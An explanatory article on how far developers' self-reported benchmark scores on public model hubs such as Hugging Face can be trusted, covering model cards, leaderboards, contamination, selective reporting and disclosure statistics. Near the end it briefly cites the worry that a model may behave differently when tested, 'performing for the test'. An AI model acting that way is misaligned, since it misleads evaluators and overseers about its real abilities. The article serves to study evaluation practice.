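# How reliable developers' self-reported evaluation results on public model hubs are

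## What a model hub publishes about a model, and who checks it

A model hub is a public website where developers upload artificial intelligence models for others to download. An upload consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The largest hub, called the Hub, belongs to the company Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models there. Many are adaptations of earlier ones. IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants at the time of the count, many of them made by open-source developers.

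Nobody can try more than a handful of these models before choosing one, so people look at test scores, and the easiest to find are on the model's own page. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, the model's author often produces these scores. A score that a developer publishes for its own model is a self-reported result. How far readers can rely on it depends on what the developer disclosed about the test and whether anyone else has repeated it.

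### Benchmarks and the software that runs them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

Someone still has to choose the evaluation setup: the wording of the prompt, how long the model may write, whether it may search the web, how many attempts it gets, and how to tell whether a free-form answer matches the key. In the sample configuration for Humanity's Last Exam in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the prompt calls for an explanation, an answer and a confidence figure, and a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades the result. A developer who used another grader would be running a slightly different test under the same name.

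An evaluation harness is the software that puts questions to a model and scores its answers. Widely used ones include the LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and Inspect. Different harnesses can give the same model different scores on the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, had published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap of almost 15 points came from using different harnesses.

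### Model cards

Developers usually report their scores in a model card, a document published alongside the model that covers its uses, training, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were concerned less with competition between models than with faults that came to light only after systems were in use. Researchers had shown, for example, that commercial face recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. Machine learning had no customary equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply to show how a part performs under different conditions.

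The card was meant to be one or two pages long, with nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as groups of people or lighting conditions), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by group, with confidence intervals where possible, because a single accuracy figure can hide differences between groups. In their example card for a smile detector, a much larger share of the detected smiles were not smiles among older men than among other groups.

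"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". It says cards are unlikely to be standardised well enough in the near term to rule out misleading results, intended or not, and recommends outside audits as a complement.

Hugging Face adopted the format for the Hub. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, each card is a text file called README.md in the model's repository, the folder that holds all its files. The company still refers developers to the original paper and asks them to describe the model's uses, limitations, training and evaluation results. Mitchell later worked on the Hub's version too. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) supplied a new template, an annotated copy of it and a tool for filling in a card without programming.

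The Hub's model card is looser than the 2018 proposal, however. Hugging Face says in *Building a model card* that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that developers may leave sections out. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no card, and half of the existing cards had fewer than about 240 words.

### From the test run to the reader's screen

Since February 2026, the Hub has also had a fixed format for individual scores, as part of its Community Evals feature. Suppose a developer wants to publish a result on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

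The developer first runs the test, normally on its own or rented computers. With Hugging Face's *Lighteval*, one of the available harnesses, a single command runs the benchmark and uploads the details. The developer therefore knows the score before deciding whether to publish it. To publish, it adds a small file to the .eval_results folder of the model's repository. The file is in YAML, a plain-text format for labelled values, and can be as short as this example from Hugging Face:

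```yaml
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 0.412
```

These are the three required fields: the benchmark dataset, the task within it, and the value. An entry with nothing else is valid.

All other fields are optional. The developer can give the date of the test; otherwise the Hub uses the date the file was added to the repository. The developer can also name the exact revision of the benchmark and add a source, such as a link to a paper or to logs of the model's answers. Free-text notes can record details of the test, for instance that the model worked without tools. If the developer includes a proof token showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's own job service, the entry gets a "verified" badge.

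The format has no separate field for the prompt, the number of attempts, the harness, or the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). Developers can disclose these only in the notes or through the source link. The format also doesn't specify a unit for the score. Hugging Face's two sample entries have the values 20.90 and 0.412, presumably a percentage and a fraction.

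The source link can lead readers to much more detail about an evaluation if the developer uses it. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group spanning many institutions, runs Every Eval Ever, a database of evaluation results described in the paper by Batzner and colleagues. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that writes the Hub's YAML file from a database record and links back to that record, where readers can find the settings and the harness version.

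Once the file is in place, the score appears on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard, a table that ranks models by their scores. According to Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, each row contains the rank, the model's name, the score, any notes and source, whether the result is verified, and the path to the YAML file. Readers can follow that path to the file. The Hub also keeps a history of changes to the file, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, so readers can see who changed a score and when. If the developer gave no source, readers can't trace the score beyond the file and its history.

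No one has to repeat the test at any point in this process. The owner of a benchmark registers a description of how to run it, but the three required fields do not show whether a developer followed that description.

Scores are corrected after publication, if at all. Any user can propose a score for any model through a pull request (a proposal to change the files in a repository), and the Hub displays the score as community-provided while the request is open. The model's author can remove the score by closing the request. Hugging Face presents this as a way to deal with disputed scores, but it also lets a developer remove an unwelcome outside result from its own model's page. The maintainers of a benchmark can also hide a model from their leaderboard if they dispute its results.

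### Where leaderboards get their numbers

The benchmark leaderboards just described collect scores that other people submit. This takes the host little effort and lets the table grow quickly, but neighbouring rows may come from different developers who used different setups.

On other leaderboards the host runs the tests. The best-known example on the Hub was the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models from 2023 until it archived the project. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards and Evaluations* states that the leaderboard was meant to provide reproducible scores and so separate "marketing fluff" from real progress. A host that tests every model itself can keep the setup constant and choose the prompts instead of leaving that to developers. However, it cannot tell from the score alone whether the test questions were in a model's training data. It also has to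 pay for the computing. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning just the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the more expensive kinds of test.

Other leaderboards rank models by users' votes. Hugging Face's *Introduction* to the subject calls them arenas and gives Chatbot Arena as an example. People compare models on a given task and vote for the better one. An arena needs no answer key, but its ranking records which answers people prefer, and those may not be the correct ones.

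### First-party and third-party results

A self-reported result is also called a first-party result. A third-party result is one that someone other than the developer produced and published, even if that party has a stake in the outcome. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a survey of published evaluations, counts a company's test of a competitor's model as third-party. Of the 248 sources in the survey that appeared after a model's release, 20 came from model providers that reported results for their own and other companies' models side by side.

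Such comparisons are common in the technical reports that accompany new models, and many of the figures in them are second-hand. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 reports on models with downloadable weights. In 22 of them, some or all of the scores for competing models came from other reports. Developers reran the competing models under one setup for only eight of the reports, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. (Language models classified the reports and no human has checked the results, so the counts may be off by a few.) When one developer's self-reported score is copied into another developer's table, a reader may mistake it for independent confirmation, though nobody has rerun the test.

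Model scores are rarely measured a second time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public results for 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark and found that for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a score, which leaves readers with no other score to compare it with. That party is often someone other than the developer, so 98.2% is not the share of developers' claims that went unchecked. Results reported only by the developer were most common (15.1%) on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, and rare (0.8%) on safety benchmarks.

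### Five ways a score can mislead

The most basic problem is missing information, because even if the number is right, the reader cannot tell what it measures. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. On the same test, Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 when the evaluator averages over tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text, and 8.79 when the evaluator averages over words. If a page reports only "perplexity", the reader cannot tell which method the evaluator used.

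Results can also be wrong because of a mistake in running the test or recording the result. Batzner and colleagues compared official HELM records with their own reruns and found that, on one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from the open model Pythia were empty and had therefore scored zero. Their local copy of the model produced answers and scored low, but above zero. HELM's results come from a third party, so developers are not the only ones who make such mistakes.

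A result fails to reproduce when someone else runs what should be the same test and gets a different number. The difference alone doesn't establish the cause. In another of the HELM comparisons, the rerun used different examples from the official run despite an identical recipe, because the software had changed the order of the dataset's rows. On a test of factual knowledge, about 8% of the individual scores differed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers.

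Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. The model can then score well from memory on tasks it could not otherwise do. Hugging Face's *Introduction* notes that contamination happens "accidentally or not". Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are available.

Selection occurs when a developer publishes only its more flattering results and leaves out, for example, weaker runs or benchmarks on which a competitor did better. The overall picture can then be too favourable even if each published figure is accurate. If a developer publishes only the best of ten runs, readers cannot tell from the score that there were nine others. If the scores vary only by chance and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points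 above the model's true mean.

Only some of this is dishonest. Developers are cheating if they train on the test questions to climb a leaderboard or hide bad runs to deceive buyers. Leaving out the temperature setting is more likely to be carelessness, and a developer that reports its best configuration may sincerely want to show what the model can do. An invented score would be fraud, but an outsider who checked it would at first see only that the result failed to reproduce, which could also happen after an honest mistake.

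## Four views on whether developers' scores can be relied on

Because a failed rerun has several possible explanations, people who work on evaluation disagree about how far to trust developers' scores. Four overlapping views recur in the debate, and some researchers hold more than one. The views differ mainly on which fault is most serious, and therefore on what to do about it.

### Scores are usable if developers disclose the setup

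The first view is that a developer's score is good evidence once readers know how the developer obtained it. Reuel and colleagues, who built Evaluation Cards, hold a version of this view. So do Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), who make a confusingly similar proposal in *EvalCards*.

Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and then tried to fill in a standard form for three models from public documents. The gaps they found do not suggest that the numbers were false. OLMo 2's developer publishes more than most, but the researchers still had to look up the benchmarks' own papers to learn which metric many of the scores used. OLMo 2's safety result was a single average over six datasets, so readers could not tell whether the model had done badly on one of them. Qwen3-4B-Base's developer announced that training covered 119 languages but did not clearly state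 which ones it had tested.

Their remedy is a short form, linked from the model card, that gives the benchmark, metric and prompting method for every score. They write that reporting is "not a marketing exercise". They also want the form to include space for outside risk assessments and to name a team that answers challenges, so they are not asking readers to take developers at their word.

Reuel and colleagues are deliberately lenient. Their cards show which details are missing but give no grades or pass marks, and they still consider a half-completed card useful. They argue that long checklists duplicate work and that few developers have adopted them. They think the problem is mainly a lack of coordination, since everyone reports in a different format, and that a shared format would let readers see the gaps.

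There is also evidence that developers are the best testers of their own models, though neither group argues this. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models on GPQA Diamond, the science test mentioned above, using different companies to host them. It kept everything else constant, and the scores varied with the host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. One did not receive the setting that controls how much OpenAI's open model gpt-oss reasons before answering, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts also did worse with newer models, which outside testers are in the greatest hurry to evaluate.

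The software interface can matter even more. On tau-bench, a test in which a model serves a simulated customer, MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. An outsider who didn't know about this would publish a score far below what the model could do, because of a fault in elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out the most a model can do.

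The difficulty with this view is that developers fill in the form themselves and can describe one run accurately while leaving out the rest. Even the field in Evaluation Cards that records whether a result is first-party or third-party is self-reported.

### Openness corrects errors

Hugging Face relies less on developers' candour. In *Community Evals* (2026), the post that launched the feature described earlier, the company complains that model cards, papers and evaluation platforms give different scores for the same model. It therefore lets anyone retest an open model and post a rival score, which others can dispute in public.

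When anyone can rerun a test, readers need not trust any single auditor, and the work is spread across many people. They could also check small models that no professional auditor would have time for. A developer who knows that others may rerun the test has a reason to be careful, even if nobody does. Hugging Face says the feature "makes the game visible" but concedes that it will not stop developers from training on test questions or close the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance.

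However, scores are corrected only if someone makes the effort, and second scores are still rare. Developers can also remove second scores they don't like from their own pages. If two scores disagree, the second may be the wrong one, for example because the tester used a faulty host. Readers who see both scores can tell that the result is disputed, but not which score is right.

Some supporters of outside scrutiny think volunteers need more than a place to post. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes protections for researchers who test in good faith, payments for finding flaws, and a centre that would pass standardised reports to everyone affected. This keeps the openness of Hugging Face's approach but adds an institution to support it.

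### Measurement must be taken out of the developer's hands

A third group thinks that developers should not measure their own models, because they have an interest in the result. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit institute AVERI to promote outside audits of the leading AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, summed up its idea as a ban on companies grading their own homework. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, argues that people can agree on this whether they see AI as a normal technology or an unusually dangerous one. He wants auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information", which goes well beyond rerunning a public test.

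Other industries have precedents for independent oversight when companies have a stake in the figures and outsiders have trouble checking them. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies.

If the same principle were applied to benchmark scores, developers would give their models to an outside body before release. That body would test all models under the same conditions and publish the results, whether or not the developers liked them. This would deal with selective reporting better than disclosure or volunteer reruns do, because developers can't withhold results that someone else controls.

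It would also help where nobody has behaved badly. For instance, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI attributes this to infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 problems could mean anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23. That range is wide enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

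Audits have their own weaknesses. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report them, and that the independence of AI auditors is a persistent concern. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for cases where an assessor announces that things look fine based on facts it keeps private. Readers then have to trust the assessor instead of the developer. Türkoğlu says that ordinary third-party scores also need enough description for readers to know what the tester measured, so the third view depends on the disclosure that the first one asks for.

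Testing every model under the same conditions can also be unfair. In tests of agents, a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its actions. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. A common scaffold is useful for comparing models, but it may understate what a model can do in the product its developer built for it. An auditor could publish scores from both the common scaffold and the developer's own, but this would cost more.

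### Accurate scores would not be enough

The fourth view, unlike the first three, is that even a correct score may not be worth having, because the benchmark may have low construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. The paper argues that a finite set of tasks cannot represent something as broad as "language understanding", and that people use benchmarks to support claims far beyond what their designers intended.

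In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

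Bean and colleagues use the mathematics competition AIME to show how an accurate score can mislead. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's success on them is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring school mathematics, and object only when people take the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

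Their review covers academic benchmarks and may miss those that companies release without peer review. Some of the classifications required judgement, and agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was only moderate. Still, so many papers lack any statistical test that a few disputed classifications would hardly change the overall finding.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt asks why benchmarks worked at all. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, test questions should be locked away, but researchers put them online and competed on them for years. Hardt argues that benchmarks worked anyway because model rankings carried over from one dataset to another. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset as unlike the image benchmark ImageNet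 as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking came out the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. On this argument, a reader can use a benchmark to tell which of two models is better, but should not treat the score itself as a measure of ability.

Hardt doubts that even the rankings of today's language models are reliable. A worse model may rank higher because its training data contained more material like the test. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top. The Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

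A small comparison of coding benchmarks supports the worry about rankings. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared the rankings of eight agents on GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test whether an agent can make software run faster. The two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently, and one agent's rank differed by five places. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency answers with a rule like GSO's reduced the number of conflicting pairs to six, so the scoring rule explained only part of the disagreement. Eight agents are too few to show how common such disagreements are.

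Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is more hopeful, arguing that a statistical model can estimate an ability such as mathematics by combining many benchmarks, even if each is flawed. Kearns fitted such a model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an existing method did. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic form of the fourth view. But combining benchmarks cancels errors only when some raise scores and others lower them. If developers have trained on many of the tests, or publish only their best runs, the errors mostly raise scores, and combining benchmarks doesn't remove them.

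Better evidence against the fourth view would show that benchmark scores predict how well models do the work readers have in mind. If two models with very different scores turn out to be equally useful for that work, the view gains support, even if the developers obtained the scores honestly.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that researchers could in principle establish.

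One open question is whether developers leave out bad scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of the Indian models Param2 and Krutrim-2 published no GPQA Diamond score, although several global models of similar size have one. Outsiders can't tell from the public record whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result. They could, however, run the missing tests on a large sample of open models. If the models did about as well as their published scores would suggest, the gaps would look like carelessness, and the first view's leniency would be reasonable. If they did markedly worse, readers should treat a missing score as a bad sign, and the case for compulsory outside testing would be stronger.

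Until someone does this, evaluators have to decide how to treat missing information. According to the LessWrong post on third-party assessment, filling gaps with a best guess gives poor performers a reason not to disclose their results, while marking developers down for gaps produces ratings that no longer reflect the best estimate of the facts and that developers can easily attack.

The views also differ over why testers disagree. In Reuel and colleagues' data, different organisations' scores for the same model and metric differed by more than 5% in about half of cases, but that threshold does not account for chance. Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and temperatures, a difference of about 12 questions out of 198 that was not statistically significant. Epoch AI also found that developers' own scores on this benchmark match independent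 runs, which supports the first view, at least for a simple multiple-choice test.

Because agents' scores depend so much on the scaffold, a useful experiment is to rerun the test with the developer's exact setup and a properly working copy of the model. If the gap closes, the setup was responsible. If developers' scores remain higher across many such reruns, inflation becomes the more likely explanation, which supports the third view. Outsiders usually getting lower scores is not enough to show inflation, because most of the technical faults that Epoch AI lists, such as truncated answers and failed requests, also lower scores.

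Contamination and selection are harder to address under the first two views. A volunteer who reruns a contaminated model on the same questions will reproduce the inflated score and appear to confirm it. Testing on new questions of the same kind is more informative. Bean and colleagues cite significant drops in scores on a fresh set of problems similar to GSM8K as a likely sign of contamination. Hardt's preferred correction is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing, so that all are equally prepared. If scores and rankings mostly held up under such checks, disclosure and public reruns might be enough. Large changes would strengthen the case for testers who keep their questions private. Measuring selection requires seeing the runs that developers did not publish. Of the four approaches, only Brundage's proposal of access to non-public information could provide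 this routinely.

It is also unclear how far the evidence from hubs applies to safety tests. Most of it concerns ordinary ability tests, on which developers want high scores. On a test of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a developer may prefer a low score, and then poor elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. Inflated scores on a hub would show that developers' incentives affect results, but not how much those incentives lower scores on safety tests. Audits with full access could measure that. The first view would pass its hardest test if audits confirmed companies' safety results, and the third would gain its strongest evidence if auditors regularly found more dangerous abilities than the companies had reported. Holders of the fourth view would still object that a model may behave differently when tested. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science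 and Technology, 2026) makes this objection to oversight built on benchmarks, which it says fail to capture how models "perform for the test".

The last dispute is about scale. Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, since the developer has already run the test and only has to write down how. Reruns cost more than they may appear to. Epoch AI says testers usually run a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results, but it could afford only four runs in its comparison of hosts. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, likewise thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. Hugging Face hopes to spread the work among volunteers, while AVERI concentrates on a few leading companies. The second view would look much stronger if volunteers posted well-documented rival scores for obscure models as well as famous ones. The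 third depends on auditors finishing before a model's release without relying on the goodwill of the companies they audit. Even if they manage it, they would be unable to cover most of the nearly two million models on the Hub.

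## How much of the information needed to check a score is published

If scores are usable once developers disclose the evaluation setup, it matters how often they do so. Several research groups have measured this. Some looked for evaluation sections in model cards, while others counted filled fields in a database of results or examined the technical reports that accompany new models. Nearly all their figures are low, but they measure different things, and the most striking one may reflect the database more than developers' practices.

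### Evaluation sections in model cards

In *What's documented in AI?*, the earliest large survey, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the Hub as of 1 October 2022. They found cards for 32,111 of them, or about 43%, and searched the cards for keywords that typically mark each section. By this measure, 74.3% of the cards covered training, but only 15.4% had an evaluation section and 17.4% a section on limitations. Less than 7% of all models on the Hub therefore had a card with an evaluation section.

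Many of these evaluation sections gave little detail. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic and found that 37.8% of the sections described the test data and 26.9% gave results. The second figure may be too low, because sorting sentences can miss scores in a table.

The most downloaded models had better documentation. The search found an evaluation section in 47% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, and these cards were on average more than twice as long as the rest. Models with a card accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so a typical user was better informed than the figures for a typical model suggest.

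The survey also gives some evidence that developers leave sections out to save effort. One of its authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Few volunteers will spend that long on a model they uploaded as an experiment. Software can do part of the work. The section on environmental impact was the rarest, with 639 examples, and 542 of those came from tools that train a model and write part of its card automatically. An evaluation harness already records many of a test run's settings, so a similar tool could publish them with the score.

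By 2025, the share of models with a card had risen to 67%, or about 1.25 million cards, according to Laufer and colleagues. Part of this growth came from automation. About 30% of the cards for adapted models contained the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Adapted models' cards were also about half as long, on average, as those of the models they came from. This is a problem for anyone interested in scores, because adapting a model changes its answers and the original model's results may no longer apply.

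A model card can also be almost empty. Some tools create cards from Hugging Face's template and leave "More information needed" under each heading. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues removed these placeholders and scanned the cards for completed sections. They covered the 456,545 models that were publicly accessible and ready to use, out of 700,072 on the Hub in June 2024. They found some form of evaluation for 15.9% of the models and documentation of risks or limitations for 2.2%. Individuals had contributed about 88% of the models, which may partly explain the low figures, since larger teams documented risks more often.

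The 15.9% from 2024 is a share of models, including those without a card, so it is comparable to the 2022 figure of below 7% and not to the 15.4%, which is a share of cards. Disclosure may therefore have more than doubled. It is unclear how much of that increase is real, because the two teams detected sections differently and the later one excluded models that were not ready to use.

Chakraborti and colleagues also asked which developers document risks. Among 7,092 models with published training data and a known size, those with an evaluation section had about 2.5 times the odds of also describing risks, after adjustment for factors such as team size and popularity. Among 789 of these models that had competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, an accuracy one standard deviation higher corresponded to 53% lower odds of documenting risks. The researchers suspect that competition for rank draws attention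 away from a model's weaknesses. Their evidence for this is fragile because only 8.7% of the 789 models, or about 69, documented any risks, and the regression had 24 explanatory variables.

### What people found when they read the cards

Automatic scans cannot measure whether a section is useful, so Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had people read the model cards. They chose the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked each card for 39 elements from Hugging Face's template and rated the information on each element as full, partial or absent, and the researchers used the majority rating.

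About 74% of the models had no evaluation details, and about 60% had no score. These figures are not quite consistent, since a card with a score contains some evaluation details. The 74% is probably an average over the separate elements of the evaluation section, such as test data, metrics and results. Either way, many developers who published a score did not explain how they obtained it.

When Kadasi and colleagues tried to check the scores, almost none of the developers had described their test data in enough detail for the original tests to be repeated. The researchers used other datasets from similar fields instead, which undermines their claim that about 88% of developers overstate their models' performance.

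The study sampled the most downloaded models, but the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads in the whole group of 1,207, so the other 400 in the sample had hardly any users. Popular models also tended to have more complete cards, with a correlation of 0.62 between completeness and download rank (1 would be a perfect match). The 74% figure therefore mostly describes models that few people rely on. It also covers only one kind of task, and developers of large general-purpose models often publish their results in a separate report.

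### What Evaluation Cards counted

Scores also appear outside model cards. For the Evaluation Cards project, published in June 2026, Reuel and colleagues collected results from leaderboards, papers and evaluation harness logs. They took these mainly from Every Eval Ever, the shared database introduced earlier.

Their software splits each record into single results, so a record with a model's scores on five benchmarks and an average becomes six entries. It then matches different spellings of the same model, benchmark or metric, so that "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as one model. Finally, it adds a description of the benchmark if a language model has drafted one from the benchmark's paper and dataset page. The resulting collection had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. English-language benchmarks and leading models are overrepresented.

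Reuel and colleagues then checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, they required only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. For an agentic benchmark, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. They counted a result as having a gap if any required field was blank.

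Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked some of the information needed to check the score. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agentic results included an evaluation plan or limits. Results for well-known models were nearly as incomplete. For example, 202 of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5 lacked at least one setting.

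A developer could pass the two-setting test without disclosing the prompt, the number of attempts or the exact version of the benchmark, so the 3.5% of results without a gap are not necessarily reproducible. However, the test is too strict for some multiple-choice results. Some harnesses take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without asking it to write anything. Temperature and length limits do not affect such a score, but leaving them blank still counts as a gap.

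A second measure, by Reuel and colleagues, looked at the benchmarks themselves. They listed 28 fields that a reader might need to interpret a benchmark's scores, including its goals, scoring method and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of the 28 filled in (10.7%).

The median benchmark's 10.7% completeness depends heavily on the automatically drafted descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the others 11%. The median benchmark has no description, but its creators may have published a detailed paper that the software had not yet processed. The 10.7% therefore seems to measure mainly how far the project had got, rather than how much benchmark creators publish.

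The true share of model-benchmark pairs with a score from only one party is probably somewhat below the 98.2% found, because the software that matched benchmark names made errors. In a sample of 200 names, it identified 77.4% correctly. If it treats two names for one benchmark as separate benchmarks, a result that two organisations reported will be counted as two results with one reporter each.

Coverage was better for well-known tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, 166 of 401 models had results from at least two organisations. But the collection contained both the developer's own result and an outsider's for only 12 of the 401.

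### Whether a blank field means that the developer disclosed nothing

Across all benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results reported by both the developer and a third party. Third parties' entries had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, while developers' entries had 0.0%. The researchers concluded that documentation has larger gaps when developers report their own results.

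The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the project's website, says that a blank means "not reported" and describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made". On that reading, the 180 pairs would show that outsiders disclosed little about their tests of these models and the developers disclosed nothing.

A field can also be blank for other reasons. The developer may have published the temperature in an appendix while the person or program that added the result to the database copied only the score. Batzner and colleagues made most fields of Every Eval Ever optional because stricter rules would have excluded many older results, so contributors can omit settings they do not know.

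The details recorded with a score depend on how the score reaches the database. A harness log lists the settings, and the converter for that harness can copy them automatically. Tables in leaderboards and papers often contain only names and numbers. Outside testers who run many models through a harness can easily contribute their logs, whereas developers tend to announce results in papers, model cards and blog posts. The gap between 0.0% and 16.6% could therefore reflect the difference between tables and logs, even if developers and outside testers were equally open.

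The database offers some evidence for this explanation. One of its fields records the platform that ran the model. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, 27% of entries had this field filled in, compared with about 2% when they counted every entry equally. Such a large difference arises only if some smaller sources usually provide the information and the largest ones almost never do, so whether a field is blank depends partly on the source format. The temperature field was similarly filled in for 23% of entries when each format had equal weight.

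The figure for developers is also suspiciously uniform. With two settings for each of 180 pairs, a single filled field would normally have raised the average to about 0.3%, so the number of filled fields was almost certainly zero. Developers differ widely in how much they publish, so it would be surprising if none had stated a temperature or length limit anywhere. The zero would be easier to explain if their results reached the database by a common route that drops these settings.

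Reuel and colleagues print an example record that shows how this can happen. It contains results for OpenAI's GPT-4o from HELM, a third-party evaluation project run at Stanford. HELM has released detailed records of its runs, and Batzner and colleagues used some of them for the reruns described earlier. But the GPT-4o entry came from a file of leaderboard scores. It lists the harness version and the platform as "unknown" and shows no temperature for the MMLU-Pro result. The entry looks poorly documented, even though HELM must have known which version of its own software it used.

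None of this shows that the developers in the 180 pairs published their settings. The published comparison counts fields in the database, so finding out would require checking the developer's own document for each pair for the temperature and length limit, which would take only days. People who have read developers' documents directly, such as Kadasi and colleagues, found frequent omissions, though in a different group of models. The disclosure rate for the 180 pairs is probably above zero, but there is no good basis for a more precise estimate.

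The distinction matters little for some purposes. A regulator or buyer comparing hundreds of models cannot search every appendix, and an automatic comparison cannot use a setting that is missing from the database. The 96.5% figure is good evidence that the combined public record is too incomplete for such comparisons. It is much weaker evidence about what developers chose to withhold, so the policymakers' guide should not treat a blank as a deliberate choice.

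### Where the comparison scores in technical reports come from

Türkoğlu avoided the database problem by using the developers' technical reports. The November 2026 study started with 171 language-model designs in a Hugging Face software library. The library's documentation linked to no paper for 80 of them. The links for the rest led to 82 papers, 64 of which were suitable, and Türkoğlu drew 40 of those at random. The models without a linked paper are likely to be the least documented, so the sample probably makes developers look more open than they are on average.

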